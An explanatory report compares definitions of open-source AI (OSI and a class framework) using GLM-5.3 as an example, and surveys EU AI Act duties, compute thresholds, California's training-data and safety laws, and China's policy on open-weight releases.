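A release qualifies for a class only if it includes every component that class requires under a suitable open licence, although Class I accepts training data under any licence or none. According to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), OSI's definition built on 11 of the components. The two schemes differ most over data. A model with some of its data withheld can still be open source under OSI's definition, but it can't reach Class I.

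GLM-5.3 fails both, as a comparison with the files and documents on Z.ai's download page shows.

| Component | OSI's definition | Class III | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Required, on open terms | Required, under an open licence | Public, but with the security-review condition |
| Training code | Required | Not required | None on the page |
| Account of the data | Complete description | Data card | None on the page |
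| Technical report | Not required | Required | A report on the earlier GLM-5 |
| Test results and model card | Not required | Required | Yes |

A permissive licence does not provide missing code or data, so switching back to the MIT licence would not be enough. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash already has that licence, and KIberblick advises companies to record the two models separately.

A release can also be complete without being open. White and colleagues give no class to a model with use restrictions, so Apertus 1.5, which comes with all its data but also a use policy, could rank below a release that reveals far less. For anyone who mainly wants to study a model, the list of public components is a better starting point than its class.

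### Models called open source that withhold most parts

In *Rethinking Open Source Generative AI* (2024), Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse compared more than 45 text and image models on 14 aspects of openness, such as access to data, code and documentation. They found that many models described as open source were open-weight at best, and their developers often withheld information about the training data. They call this "open-washing" because a company gets credit for openness while avoiding scrutiny.

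Islam and Zaman's newer check of open-weight releases supports the same conclusion, but some developers now choose their words more carefully. Willison (2026) credits Moonshot with consistently calling Kimi K3 "open weight". On its download page, Z.ai calls GLM-5.3 an "open-weights" model but claims the best "open-source" results in the next sentence.

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse also warned that European law would reward the label, since it exempts open-source models from some duties.

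### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act covers what it calls general-purpose AI models, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains who has to do what. As a rough guide, a model counts if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, images or video. Its developer has five main duties:

1. Keep technical documentation and give it to the authorities on request.
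2. Give information to companies that build the model into their own systems.
3. Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
4. Publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content.
5. Appoint a representative in the EU, if the developer is based elsewhere.

The developer of a free and open-source model is exempt from the duties to document the model, provide information to other companies and appoint a representative. To qualify, the developer must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. The licence must let people use, change and share the model, and the developer can't charge for any of this. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, because publishing the weights reveals little about that data.

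The Commission doesn't accept licences that forbid commercial use or require separate terms from large users, so it would almost certainly reject Kimi K3's licence. Unlike OSI, it does tolerate narrow safety restrictions. Z.ai could try to defend its security review as one of these, but the review depends on a company's revenue, so it looks more like a commercial condition. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle such questions.

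A model with "systemic risk" loses the exemption whatever its licence. The Act presumes that a model has this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A common estimate for the main training run is

operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

This gives roughly 1.2 × 10²⁴ for the larger Olmo 3 (32 billion weights, about 6 trillion tokens), well below the threshold, and 3.6 × 10²⁵ for Llama 3.1 405B (about 15 trillion tokens), well above it. For a mixture-of-experts model, only the weights used for each token count. A model's size alone doesn't determine whether it crosses the threshold, although Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026) gives the limit as 70 billion weights. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it is as capable as the most advanced ones.

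The developer of a model with systemic risk must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It must also run adversarial tests on the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. It can argue that its model doesn't belong in this group, but the duties continue until the Commission agrees. People who fine-tune a published model rarely have these duties, because they legally become its provider only if they use more than a third of the original training computation.

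These duties start when a model first reaches the EU market, including through an API. A developer with a staged release therefore has to publish its data summary when it opens the API to European customers, even if it releases the weights and data months later or never. A model kept in-house can also fall under the Act. Andrš (2026) explains in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that a model counts as being on the market if a company relies on it internally to provide a service to others. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026) argues that this still leaves a gap for models in pure research and testing, such as the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face.

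The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, though models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. According to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026), the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million. The Commission's AI Office sent the first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. An order to withdraw public weights would not remove copies already downloaded.

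A separate rule requires AI-generated content to carry a machine-readable mark. Mayer Brown (2026) gives 2 December 2026 as the rule's starting date, and Huxiu notes that open-source systems get no exemption. The rule applies to systems, so a company that builds a product on someone else's weights must ensure the product adds the mark.

### California's laws and the proposals in Congress

Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data on their websites. The law applies to generative AI offered to Californians, whether or not they pay, and has no exemption for open-source models. The summary must cover the sources or owners of the datasets, their approximate size, when the developer collected them, and whether they include copyrighted works or personal information.

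SB 53, also in force since January 2026, covers safety documents for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. A developer of such a model with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks. When it deploys a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessment and say how far outside evaluators took part. Huxiu notes that the main disclosure duties begin with deployment, not training. Letting others download the weights counts as deployment, as does API access.

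As methods improve, equally capable models can be trained with less compute and fall below a fixed threshold. At the sixfold annual gain that Ho and colleagues estimated, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations to train would need about 1.7 × 10²⁵ a year later, which is below California's threshold but above the EU's.

New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect at the start of 2027. None of these state laws requires developers to get approval before publishing weights.

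Some members of Congress want the federal government to be able to block dangerous models. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three proposals that would allow this. One, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before any advanced model is released. None of the three is law yet, so developers have no duty to follow them.

For now, the law in both places requires developers to describe their data and, for the largest models, their safety work, but leaves almost everything else up to them.

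| Part | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| Paper and safety documents | Documentation for authorities, with an exemption for some open-source models | Public safety framework and risk summary from large developers of the largest models |
| Weights | No duty to publish, but publication is a condition of the open-source exemption | No duty to publish |
| Training and inference code | No duty to publish | No duty to publish |
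| Training data | Public summary and copyright policy | Public summary |

### China's position on open weights

China encourages open releases but hasn't promised to allow all of them. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for openness and sharing in AI, but also for security and control. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, takes this as a sign that the government hasn't decided how to balance the two. The government could have stopped the releases of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 and didn't, so officials presumably found the risks acceptable.

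Webster doubts that fear of political dissent would change the policy, since the government already monitors online activity closely and the best models need expensive hardware. A serious cyberattack or a demonstration that a model could help create a pathogen seems more likely to change it. Even then, officials could require better safeguards instead of forbidding publication. They may also expect American companies, which are some months ahead, to encounter new dangers first, giving them time to react.

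Others think a change could come sooner. In July, Shen (2026) reported in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* that policy analysts saw a possible shift as Chinese models caught up with the frontier. Huxiu raises the possibility of limits on exporting the most advanced weights. Companies can also stop publishing for their own reasons. Alibaba offered the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 only through its API, which Webster attributes mainly to its cloud business. It then published the largest Qwen 3.8 model under a custom licence. A foreign laboratory that depends on Chinese weights should keep its own copies of the files and their licences, since a new rule or business plan could end the supply of later models without affecting the ones it already has.
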